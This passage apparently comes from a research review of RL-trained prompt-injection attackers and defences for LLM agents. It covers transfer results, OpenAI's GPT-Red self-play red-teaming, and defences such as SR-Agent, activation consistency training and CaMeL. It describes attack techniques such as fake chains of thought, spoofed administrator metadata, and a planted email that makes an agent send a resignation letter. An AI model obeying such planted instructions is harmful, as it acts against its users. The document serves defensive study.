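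The closest measurement compares training with prompting. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained attackers to write indirect prompt injections. One version wrote a series of attacks and earned a reward for making each one different from those before it. Its attacks were nearly as varied as those of a model that had only been prompted. Attackers trained without this reward gained no variety from writing a series, even when prompted for it. Since TAP also uses a prompted model to propose injections, this is weak evidence that search produces attacks at least as varied as a trained attacker's, although TAP's pruning could remove some of that variety.

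*PIPETTE* rules out TAP and genetic search as ways to build training sets because they need too many runs. The genetic search makes up to 248 attempts on each of the 560 AgentDyn pairs, so it could take 138,880 runs, compared with 16,000 for PISmith. It stops at its first success on each pair, so it would yield at most 560 attacks. Researchers could test variety directly by sorting those attacks by technique and comparing them with an equal number from a trained attacker.

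## Do learned attacks work on other tasks and other models?

The simplest way to reuse a learned attack on a new task or model is to copy a finished injection unchanged. Someone who has the attacker model can also have it write new injections or, with enough queries, train it again on the new victim. In published tests, finished injections usually lose most of their success on a new model, while attacker models trained directly against that model do well. Results for attacker models used without further training vary widely.

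### Finished injections on a new model

Xu and colleagues collected 25 injections per domain that had hijacked the GPT-4V web agent and tried them on the same agent running on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Of the 100 injections, 18 worked, with 15 in medicine, two in cooking, one in housing and none in finance. An attacker trained directly on the Gemini agent succeeded in 99.8% of cases, so the agent was easy to hijack, though rarely with injections that had worked on GPT-4V.

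Training on GPT-4V may even have made the injections transfer less well to other models. When Xu and colleagues tried untrained injections on the Gemini agent, hand-written ones meant for GPT-4V agents worked in 25.0% of cases, and ones that GPT-4 drafted without feedback worked in 28.0%. The comparison is rough because the test of transferred injections was small, but the trained injections had no visible advantage on the Gemini agent.

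Chen and colleagues ran a broader test with AutoInject suffixes trained on GPT-5-nano. The suffixes came from five banking cases, with three training runs on each. Each suffix comes after a template that states the attacker's goal, so the same suffix can be reused for another goal. For comparison, they also trained RL-Hammer on GPT-5-nano and used its attacker model to write a new injection for each test case.

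One test paired a single attacker goal with each of the 16 banking user tasks. The other used eight pairs of user task and attacker goal, two from each AgentDojo domain. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Victim | One goal, AutoInject | One goal, RL-Hammer | Eight pairs, AutoInject | Eight pairs, RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 22.9 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
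| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9 | 4.2 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7 | 0.0 | 55.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-nano (used in training) | – | – | 10.0 | 25.0 |

AutoInject's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1.7% in one test and 55.8% in the other. Because the model was the same, most of the difference must have come from the choice of tasks and goals. On the eight pairs, the suffixes worked far better on Gemini 2.5 Flash than on GPT-5-nano, the model they were trained on. A high transfer rate may therefore simply mean that the new model is easier to hijack.

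The template accounts for an unknown part of these successes, because the transfer results don't include the template alone on the same cases. Across all of AgentDojo, the template without any suffix hijacks GPT-4o-mini in 22.9% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 23.6%.

Eight pairs are also too few to represent AgentDojo's 949. In any one run, each pair accounts for 12.5 points of the success rate. Chen and colleagues averaged 15 runs for AutoInject and three for RL-Hammer, but every run used the same eight pairs, so extra runs can't correct for an unusual selection. They describe AutoInject's lead as statistically significant on four of the five victims, but their table marks it as significant on only three. A significant lead would probably recur on these eight pairs, but it might not hold on other tasks.

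The comparison with RL-Hammer also favours AutoInject because Chen and colleagues chose its five source cases for their high success rates, so the suffixes were probably better than typical ones. Two of the five cases also had the same attacker goal as the single-goal test. A real attacker would choose their best suffixes too, but RL-Hammer had no such selection.

In the eight-pair test, AutoInject's suffixes often kept the agent from completing the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 50.0% of user tasks without an attack and only 6.7% with the suffixes. GPT-4o-mini's completion rate fell from 75.0% to 37.5%. RL-Hammer caused similar losses. A user whose task fails has a reason to check what the agent did, so the 55.8% success rate overstates how often the attack would go unnoticed.

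### An attacker model on a new victim

Wen and colleagues trained a separate RL-Hammer attacker for each of several victims and tested each attacker on all the others. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, against commercial models on InjecAgent. Bold marks the victims used in training. Every training run also included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the easy victim.

| Trained on | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
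|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 41 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | **98** | 7 | 1 | 0 | 38 | 56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 59 | 5 | **92** | 0 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | 80 | 63 | **29** | **72** | 6 | 17 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46 | 2 | 1 | 0 | **83** | 36 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 8 | **77** | 24 |
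| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 63 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **92** |

Most attacks worked poorly on models the attacker had not trained on. Among the six commercial models that served as the main training victims, the median success rate on such a model was 7%. The attacker trained on GPT-4o did much better against Gemini 2.5 Flash, hijacking it in 56% of cases, which Wen and colleagues cite as evidence that their attacks transfer.

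How well an attack transfers to a new model seems to depend heavily on how easy that model is to hijack. Every attacker trained on a commercial model hijacked GPT-4o-mini in at least 46% of cases, although none had trained on it. GPT-5 resisted nearly all attacks except those from the attacker trained on it.

Whether two models come from the same developer is a poor predictor of whether an attack will transfer between them. The attacker trained on GPT-5-mini never hijacked GPT-5, while the one trained on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hijacked OpenAI's GPT-4o in 63% of cases. Attacks can also transfer much better in one direction than the other, as they did between the two Claude models. The clearest case of transfer within a family was from Meta-SecAlign-8B to Meta-SecAlign-70B, with a 99% success rate. Those two models share a defensive training method as well as a developer, which may explain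 why the same injections worked on both.

These tests use new victims but nearly the same tasks, because the attackers had already trained on the goals. RL-Hammer often puts the same few sentences around every goal, so using its attacker model against a new victim is much like reusing a finished attack string.

### How well do gradient-search strings transfer?

Commercial agents' weights are private, so strings found by gradient search on another model must transfer to work on them. In Wen and colleagues' best transfer results, GCG strings succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 1% on GPT-4o. Inserting the attacker's goal without any optimization succeeded 2% and 0% of the time, respectively.

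RL-Hammer, when also trained only on open models, did better. The attacker trained on Llama and Meta-SecAlign-8B reached 41% on GPT-4o-mini and 11% on GPT-4o, but the one trained on Llama alone reached only 2% and 0%, no better than GCG. Reinforcement learning alone therefore didn't produce attacks that transferred to other models. The gain came from adding Meta-SecAlign-8B, which resists injection, to the training.

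GCG also had little success that could transfer. With full access to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it succeeded in 32% of cases, compared with 31% for the unaltered goal. On Meta-SecAlign-8B, it succeeded in 21%. A stronger gradient method might produce strings that transfer better.

Xu and colleagues attacked web agents with GCG strings optimized on LLaVA-NeXT, an open vision-language model, and the strings never worked on GPT-4V or Gemini 1.5. Injections from their own method succeeded 18.0% of the time when moved from GPT-4V to Gemini, but all of these had already succeeded on a commercial agent.

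### An attacker model on new tasks

PISmith's main AgentDojo test also involved new tasks. Yin and colleagues trained each attacker on part of the office-workspace domain and tested it on all four domains, using the same victim model for training and testing, so only the tasks changed. ASR@1 and ASR@10 were 24% and 38% against GPT-5-nano, 62% and 78% against GPT-4o-mini, and 64% and 81% against GPT-4.1-nano.

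The full benchmark includes the workspace cases used for training, which raises these figures. Training used 280 of AgentDojo's 949 pairs, or about 30%. An ASR@10 of 38% corresponds to about 361 hijacked pairs, so even if PISmith succeeded on every training pair, it must have hijacked at least 81 of the other 669, or 12%. The true share is probably higher, but it can't be calculated from the overall figure.

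Adding AgentDyn's GitHub tasks to the training data raised the ASR@1 against GPT-5-nano to 52% and the ASR@10 to 75%. By the same calculation, this second attacker must have hijacked almost two-thirds of the pairs outside the original training set. Its training set was both larger and more varied, so the experiment can't show whether size or variety mattered.

On AgentDyn, the second attacker reached an ASR@1 of 60% and an ASR@10 of 88%, compared with 1% for a plain instruction. Those figures include the GitHub cases the attacker was trained on.

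The text benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison between attackers, though they involve no tool calls. Yin and colleagues trained PISmith and RL-Hammer on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, with Meta-SecAlign-8B as the defended victim, and tested them on that dataset and 12 others. PISmith's ASR@1 was 94% on the training dataset and averaged 86% on the others. RL-Hammer's fell from 78% to 46%.

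Two attackers trained on the same data can differ sharply in how well they work on new tasks. PISmith and RL-Hammer both did worst on a dataset of long documents where the user tells the model to output only the answer, but PISmith still succeeded in 61% of single attempts, compared with 1% for RL-Hammer.

Yin and colleagues also trained PISmith on 300 examples from three datasets instead of 100 from one, and its average ASR@1 on these benchmarks rose from 87% to 99%. The two added datasets can account for less than a third of that gain, even if the new attacker always succeeded on them. The rest came from datasets that were still absent from training.

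RL-Hammer also had trouble with new domains in Chen and colleagues' tests. They trained it only on banking cases. Against GPT-5-nano, it succeeded on both banking pairs in the eight-pair test but failed on all six from other domains. Their training run was short, so a fully trained RL-Hammer might do better.

### Slingshot, an attacker that talks to the agent

*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) trains an attacker called Slingshot that sends messages directly to an agent instead of planting text for it to read. The agent has access to private data and tools, and it recognizes Slingshot as an outsider. Slingshot has no tools and tries to get the agent to make tool calls it would normally refuse. The attack differs from indirect prompt injection, but the training signal is similar because AgentDojo's software checks whether the agent made the required tool calls or revealed a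 particular secret.

Slingshot is a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters, trained to attack a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. Nellessen and Kachman ran the victim with two system prompts, one of which included an instruction to watch for security problems. Slingshot therefore trained against an easier and a harder victim, much as RL-Hammer did. Another language model gave partial reward for attempts that followed a coherent strategy, and the software reduced the reward if the agent refused or ended the conversation.

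On 41 hard tasks kept out of training, Slingshot succeeded in 67.0% of attempts. The same Qwen model without training succeeded in 1.7%, even when its prompt suggested manipulative strategies. The second figure is low partly because Nellessen and Kachman kept only tasks on which the untrained model succeeded at least once but in no more than 6% of attempts.

The test tasks may also closely resemble the training tasks. Nellessen and Kachman wrote a set of scenarios by hand and expanded them into 575 variants by changing the phrasing or a detail, such as which identity document to steal. They sorted the variants by difficulty and used 70 for training and the hardest 41 for testing. Variants of one scenario could be in both sets, so the 67.0% is better evidence of success on harder versions of familiar tasks than on new kinds of task.

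Slingshot was then tested, without further training, on 11 other models. The table compares it with the untrained Qwen model, given either a plain prompt that states only the goal and the conversation's rules or the manipulative prompt. It shows ASR in percent for the model Slingshot was trained to attack and eight of the 11 others.

| Victim | Untrained, plain prompt | Untrained, manipulative prompt | Slingshot |
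|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (used in training) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1 | 9.5 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7 | 28.3 | 56.0 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0 | 8.0 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4 | 3.3 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.4 | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Slingshot succeeded in 56.0% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but an untrained model that simply asked succeeded in 40.7% (first column). Training added about 15 points there and about 32 on DeepSeek V3.1. On the three most resistant victim models, Slingshot did slightly worse than the untrained model with the manipulative prompt. GPT-5-nano and Claude 3 Haiku refused about 99% of Slingshot's attempts.

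Slingshot learned to write short commands of about 70 tokens, worded like instructions to software, rather than the elaborate persuasion Nellessen and Kachman had expected. Allowing up to three messages per conversation instead of one raised peak success during training only from 73.1% to 77.4%. They conclude that some models share a vulnerability to text that looks like a system instruction, which would explain how one style of message could work on models from different companies.

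The same style may explain the failures. Slingshot learned its commands by training against a fairly weak victim, and newer models may have learned to refuse such commands. The same may be true of the forceful orders that the curriculum attacker in *Climbing the Hill* wrote after training against GPT-4o-mini.

Slingshot's success rate was 39.2% on Meta-SecAlign-8B and 11.5% on the ordinary Llama model it is based on. Nellessen and Kachman suggest that training against prompt injection made the model weaker against other attacks. But there was a similar gap with the plain prompt, which succeeded 20.0% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B and 0.4% on the ordinary model, so Meta-SecAlign-8B was more willing to comply with direct requests in general. Its defence relies on marking outside content as untrusted, but in this test the attacker's messages arrived as ordinary user messages.

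### Training again on the new victim

Training the attacker model directly against the new victim gave the highest success rates in these comparisons. AdvAgent's 99.8% on Gemini 1.5 and the bold figures for RL-Hammer come from such training. But the attacker was trained from an ordinary language model each time, so the results show that a training method works on several victims. They do not show that training against one victim helps with the next.

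The curriculum attacker improved greatly when training continued from its existing weights on Muse-Spark-1.2, but the same approach failed for RL-Hammer's Llama-trained attacker on GPT-4o. Their different starting success rates probably explain this. The curriculum attacker already hijacked Muse-Spark-1.2 in 14.2% of attempts, while RL-Hammer's attacker hijacked GPT-4o in none of its 100 test cases and so had almost nothing to learn from.

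If that is right, a quick transfer test can show whether an old attacker is a good starting point for training against a new model. RL-Hammer's GPT-4o attacker hijacks Gemini 2.5 Flash in 56% of cases, so it would be a promising start for training on Gemini. The GPT-5-mini attacker, at 0% on GPT-5, would be a poor start for GPT-5. However, training on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 together produced the attacker that reached 72% on GPT-5, so a score of zero doesn't rule out every approach.

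Training the attacker again on a different model can also fail. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* describes an InjecAgent case in which an agent opening a recipe page reads an instruction to transfer $500. Both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version with added defensive training ignored the benchmark's original injection. After 20 epochs, an RL-Hammer attacker trained on the undefended model could hijack it, but one trained on the defended version still failed. This is a single case, and 20 epochs is half of RL-Hammer's usual training, so a longer run might have succeeded.

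## How do developers use trained attackers, and which defences hold up against them?

Developers train attackers against their own agents to measure how often a new model is hijacked and to collect prompt injections for retraining it. OpenAI has described this work in the most detail, first for its browser agent and then for its general-purpose models, but nearly all the figures come from OpenAI itself. Academic groups have tested several published defences by training a new attacker against each one.

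### The attacker for ChatGPT Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In agent mode, a model views pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, including on sites where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to hijack this agent. OpenAI built the attacker from a frontier model, whereas most academic attackers start from small open ones.

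The attacker can test an injection before submitting it. While it reasons, it sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the victim agent on content that includes the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before committing to a final version.

That record shows whether the agent missed the injection, noticed and dismissed it, or accepted it but sent the email to the wrong address. The attacker can revise the draft accordingly, which makes sparse rewards less of a problem.

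OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning, so outside attackers can't train on it. The company also knows its own defences and has more computing power than most attackers. It hopes to use these advantages to find attacks before outsiders do, but it could still fail, because an outsider needs only one attack that OpenAI has missed.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email, sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, and never writes the reply. This departs much further from the user's task than typing the wrong company's name into a box. OpenAI says its attacker can cause harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps, but gives no success rate.

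OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently work. By the time of the post, it had released one retrained model to all Atlas users. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. It can add techniques seen in real attacks to the same process. The post doesn't give attack success rates from before and after retraining, so it doesn't show how much the process helped.

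### GPT-Red trains against defenders that are also learning

In July 2026, OpenAI described a more general attacker called GPT-Red. It learns through self-play, which means that the attacker and the models it attacks train at the same time. One round, as *GPT-Red* sets it out, works like this:

1. The software picks a task, a defender model, an attacker goal and a place where the attacker may write, such as one search result.
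2. GPT-Red drafts an injection, tests it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject injections that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. A rejected injection earns zero.
4. The defender continues its task with the final injection in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the injection achieved its goal. The defender earns one if it resisted the injection and finished the user's task. Training then updates both models.

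Because the defender has to finish the task, it can't earn the reward by refusing to do anything.

GPT-Red can change only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, which is a realistic limit. Its access to the victim is less realistic. OpenAI calls it black-box, but GPT-Red often receives the victim's token likelihoods and sometimes the full record of what the victim did.

OpenAI made the training cases by adapting tasks it already used to train its models, including web browsing, email and calendar tools, calls to developers' own functions, and programming. For agents that read screenshots, GPT-Red generates images containing instructions. Its cases cover a far wider range than InjecAgent's 30 direct-harm goals or AgentDojo's four domains.

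Training against several defenders at once helped keep the attacks varied. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. OpenAI later trained an attacker against nine frozen models and tried the injections that succeeded against each model on the other eight. They didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each model's weaknesses. Attackers trained against a defender that wasn't also learning became strong against that defender but did worse against others.

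In one experiment, OpenAI compared trained attackers with prompted ones as a source of training data. It trained a smaller GPT-5 model against self-play attackers, a frozen model that was only prompted to attack, or a frozen model that could also test its drafts. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The experiment covered direct injection, in which users try to override a developer's instructions, but not attacks through text planted for an agent to read.

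The main training run started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, so few outside groups could afford to repeat it. OpenAI calls it the largest documented training run devoted to safety.

The best-known attack from this work is the fake chain of thought. GPT-Red writes text that resembles the victim's private reasoning, and the victim treats the planted instruction as its own earlier conclusion. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Chris Choquette-Choo compares this to telling people that 1+1=3 and that they have already checked it. According to OpenAI's paper, another research group discovered the same attack at about the same time.

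### How strong is GPT-Red?

OpenAI's main comparison of GPT-Red with human attackers uses scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the victim. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%, according to OpenAI's post on *GPT-Red*. OpenAI ran the test on its own copy of the competition, and the scenarios and goals differ from those in GPT-Red's training.

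Part of that gap comes from being able to test drafts on the victim. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single injection without seeing how the victim responded. It did much better when it could query the victim, and GPT-Red did better still. The difference between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with the same query access is therefore a better measure of what training added. OpenAI cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never would.

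In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to get a programming agent to leak data in ten tasks. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. Ten tasks are too few to measure the size of GPT-Red's advantage.

GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attack in a simulation and then sent it to the real agent. The attack cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. It included false metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This is good evidence that an attack developed in simulation can work on the real system, but OpenAI had a close copy of that system to use, and someone attacking a stranger's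 agent would have to build one.

### What OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. For one set of tests, it ranked successful attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. It also excluded whole datasets and all programming-agent tasks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these held-back tests. At the lower end of that range, training on GPT-Red's attacks had left some gaps in kinds of task the model hadn't practised.

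The most widely repeated gains are against direct injection. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. On OpenAI's hardest direct injection benchmark, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Resistance to fake chains of thought rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6.

Indirect injection, which uses planted instructions, still succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The figures come from the updated system card, the document OpenAI publishes with a model's test results. They are shares of attempts in OpenAI's tests and don't estimate how often a deployed agent would be at risk.

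The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that even a success rate below 4% can add up over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% chance each time would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts. In practice, successes tend to cluster in a few cases, so some tasks would be riskier than this estimate suggests and others much safer.

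OpenAI's test may also understate what a freshly trained attacker could do. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could revise its drafts during the test, but it had never trained against GPT-5.6. The curriculum-trained attacker in *Climbing the Hill* trained directly against Luna and hijacked it in 66% of single attempts on AgentDyn. The two tests used different tasks and software, so the gap between 2.94% and 66% has several possible causes. Even so, Luna was slightly more robust than Terra in OpenAI's test, but the curriculum-trained attackers hijacked Luna far more easily than Terra.

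OpenAI is the only source for the gains reported for GPT-5.6, and for the claim that the model kept its general abilities and didn't start refusing ordinary requests. It keeps GPT-Red internal, so nobody outside the company can rerun the tests. OpenAI's paper says that earlier versions of GPT-Red contributed to training from GPT-5.2 onwards, but its blog post says from GPT-5.3.

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from September 2026, is significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol was. Jailbreaks come from users, so this claim is little evidence of how well the model resists instructions hidden in a web page. In the alignment part of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that seeing no failures in an evaluation doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The same warning applies to injection tests.

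Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, shows that the success of attacks depends heavily on the number of attempts and the type of agent. The blog SuperAlign reports that, without extra safeguards, attacks on an agent that operates a computer through the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1%. Attacks on a programming agent with a restricted set of tools had a 0% success rate after 200 attempts, with or without safeguards. If each attempt on the screen-based agent had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others.

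### Training a model to prefer the user's instruction

Outside the large companies, researchers most often test trained attackers against Meta-SecAlign, a set of Llama models trained with DPO to ignore injected instructions. Its developers also added a separate role for untrusted content, so the models can distinguish outside text by its format.

Fixed attacks make Meta-SecAlign-70B look very strong. On 32 hard AgentDojo cases, hand-written templates hijacked it only 0 to 3% of the time, while AutoInject succeeded 21.9% of the time. With so few cases, AutoInject's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 39%, but even 11% is well above the templates' rate.

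A fully trained RL-Hammer almost completely defeated the smaller Meta-SecAlign-8B. One possible reason is that Meta-SecAlign was trained on a general set of instructions and questions with synthetic injections added. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* notes that such examples lack the long sequences of tool calls that real agents make.

### Training an agent on its own mistakes

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* tries to fix this by training the agent on complete tasks, using examples of its own wrong actions. The researchers started with 402 user tasks that require several tool calls, such as booking a hotel or managing files, and a record of how an expert completed each one. They planted instructions in about 38% of the tool results but left the correct actions unchanged, since the agent should ignore them.

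At each step, the untrained agent proposed three actions, some of which followed the injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote a short reflection. It restated the user's goal, identified the planted instruction, and explained why the expert's action was better than the agent's mistakes and what those mistakes might have caused. The researchers trained the agent to write this reflection and then take the expert's action. The loss at one step is

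$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P_\theta(C\mid H)-\log P_\theta(a\mid H,\,C)$$

where $H$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far, $C$ is the reflection and $a$ is the expert's action. The first term teaches the agent to write the reflection, and the second teaches it to act correctly after writing it.

The table compares the resulting agent, SR-Agent, with undefended models and Meta-SecAlign-8B. The utility column gives results on AgentDojo's user tasks without an attack, and the template column gives ASR for AgentDojo's standard injection. The last column gives ASR on InjecAgent for RL-Hammer attackers trained separately against each model, averaged over two training runs. All figures are percentages.

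| Victim | Utility | Template | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.8 | 7.6 | 98.5 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 23.7 | 1.0 | 69.5 |
| SR-Agent (Llama) | 37.1 | 1.3 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.8 | 17.0 | 59.5 |
| SR-Agent (Qwen3-8B) | 51.6 | 1.1 | 17.0 |

The template hijacked both Llama-based defences about 1% of the time, but RL-Hammer hijacked SR-Agent a quarter as often as the other. A developer who tested only with the template would have had no security reason to prefer SR-Agent.

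The Llama version of SR-Agent completed more user tasks than the undefended model, but the Qwen version's completion rate was about nine points lower than without the defence. Llama's gain may come partly from training on expert tool use, since the original model was poor at these tasks.

The comparison with the agent's own mistakes was essential to the defence. The researchers trained another version of Qwen3-8B on reflections that restated the goal and identified the injection but left out the mistakes. RL-Hammer hijacked it 65.0% of the time, slightly more often than the undefended model. It hijacked a version trained on the same expert actions without reflections 60.0% of the time. Training the model to point out injections therefore did not protect it against an attacker trained to get past that behaviour.

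SR-Agent also depends on reasoning before it acts. When reasoning was turned off in the Qwen version, the template's success rate against it rose from 1.05% to 14.33%. Giving the original Qwen3-8B the same written advice without any training reduced the template's success rate only from 16.97% to 14.75%, which fits the earlier finding that defensive prompts did little against AdvAgent.

These attackers trained for 20 epochs, half of RL-Hammer's usual schedule, so the measured success rates are probably too low for some victims. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign-8B was highest in the final epoch, and Wen and colleagues' longer run reached 98%. SR-Agent's results show less sign of a further rise, since the attacker's success rate on Llama peaked at 26.5% after 13 epochs and then fell. A longer run, or an attacker that explores more, such as PISmith, would be a stronger test. RL-Hammer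 attacked SR-Agent only on InjecAgent's single tool calls, so SR-Agent's resistance to a trained attacker over a long task is unknown.

### Matching the model's internal state

A second approach trains the model's internal activations instead of its responses. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, from May 2026, uses pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains an injection. Activation consistency training (ACT) makes the model's activations after the injected prompt resemble those after the clean one. If the two match just before the model starts to respond, the injection should have little influence on what it does next.

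The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(p_{\text{attacked}})[\ell,t]-h_{\theta_0}(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\big\|^2$$

Here $h[\ell,t]$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $\theta$ are the weights being trained, and $\theta_0$ are the original model's fixed weights. The sum over $t$ covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, typically about six. These are formatting markers that close the user's message and open the model's response.

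ACT needs no example responses, which is convenient when a model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning. The researchers compared it with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains the model to reproduce its full response to the clean prompt, including the reasoning. Both methods used 500 attacked prompts and 500 harmless ones.

The tests involve no tools. An attack succeeds if the model begins its response with the word "Hacked". The researchers trained a separate attacker against each defended model using GRPO, and counted a case as a success if any of eight injections worked. The fixed-attack column is an average over four types of template. All figures are percentages.

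| Model | Undefended, trained attacker | ACT, fixed attacks | ACT, trained attacker | BCT, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100.0 | 0.2 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 0.7 | 59.3 | 94.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9 | 34.2 | 49.5 | 42.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0 | 39.3 | 37.0 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100.0 | 2.0 | 96.3 | 98.1 |

ACT held up better than BCT on four of the five models, but it didn't make any of them secure. Gemma-4-E4B resisted 98% of the fixed attacks but almost none of the trained attacker's cases. Some models also became less accurate on a set of classification tasks without attacks. After ACT, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 72.1%, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 80.0% to 68.3%.

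The trained attacker used against GPT-OSS-20B seems to have been weak. It succeeded in only 37.0% of cases, even with eight tries at each, while the fixed templates averaged 39.3%. At least one type of template must have worked at least as often as that average, so the attacker apparently failed to learn something that a known template already exploits. The 37.0% is therefore better read as a minimum estimate of the model's vulnerability.

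The researchers based this attacker on AutoInject but had trouble reproducing its results. AutoInject's nonsense examples worked poorly in their setting, while hand-written injections in ordinary English succeeded 82–88% of the time on the same models, so they showed the attacker 16 of those instead. They also dropped AutoInject's comparison between suffixes from the reward. For about the first 200 training steps, before real successes became common, the comparison had encouraged suffixes that were different rather than effective.

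None of this shows that AutoInject's published results are wrong, because Chen and colleagues attacked agents with tools and trained on one case at a time. ACT's figures therefore come from a different attacker. When a defence does well against "an RL-trained attacker", readers need to know whether that attacker was strong. Success on an undefended model isn't enough to establish this, because all five attackers here hijacked undefended models at least 90% of the time, including the one that seems to have been weak against defended GPT-OSS-20B.

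### Screening content before the agent reads it

A detector is a separate model that looks for planted instructions and blocks or removes them. It can protect an agent whose model the developer can't retrain. But an attacker who can query both the detector and the agent can train against them together, earning a reward only when an injection gets past the detector and hijacks the agent. Training is harder because successes are rarer at first, but the attacker can still succeed.

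Strict detectors also block useful content. Emails, recipes and software manuals are full of instructions, and a user may want the agent to follow some of them. A detector therefore has to identify which instructions the user would want followed, the same task the agent fails at when an attacker hijacks it.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Retraining and screening reduce the chance that an injection works. Another kind of defence limits what an injection can do even if it fools the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such defence, CaMeL, which sets the agent's plan before any model reads untrusted content.

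CaMeL uses two models. The first sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes the plan as a short program of tool calls. The second reads emails and web pages but can't call tools, and can only return values for the program to use, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the values against security rules before a sensitive call.

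The resignation attack would fail against such a system. A plan for an out-of-office reply has no step for sending a letter to the chief executive, and no wording in an email could add one. An attacker trained toward that goal would receive zero reward on every attempt, even with a larger budget or an easier starting victim. A resistant model such as GPT-5.6-Terra is different, because its record of zero successful attacks in 1,800 attempts turned out to be only a starting point for further training.

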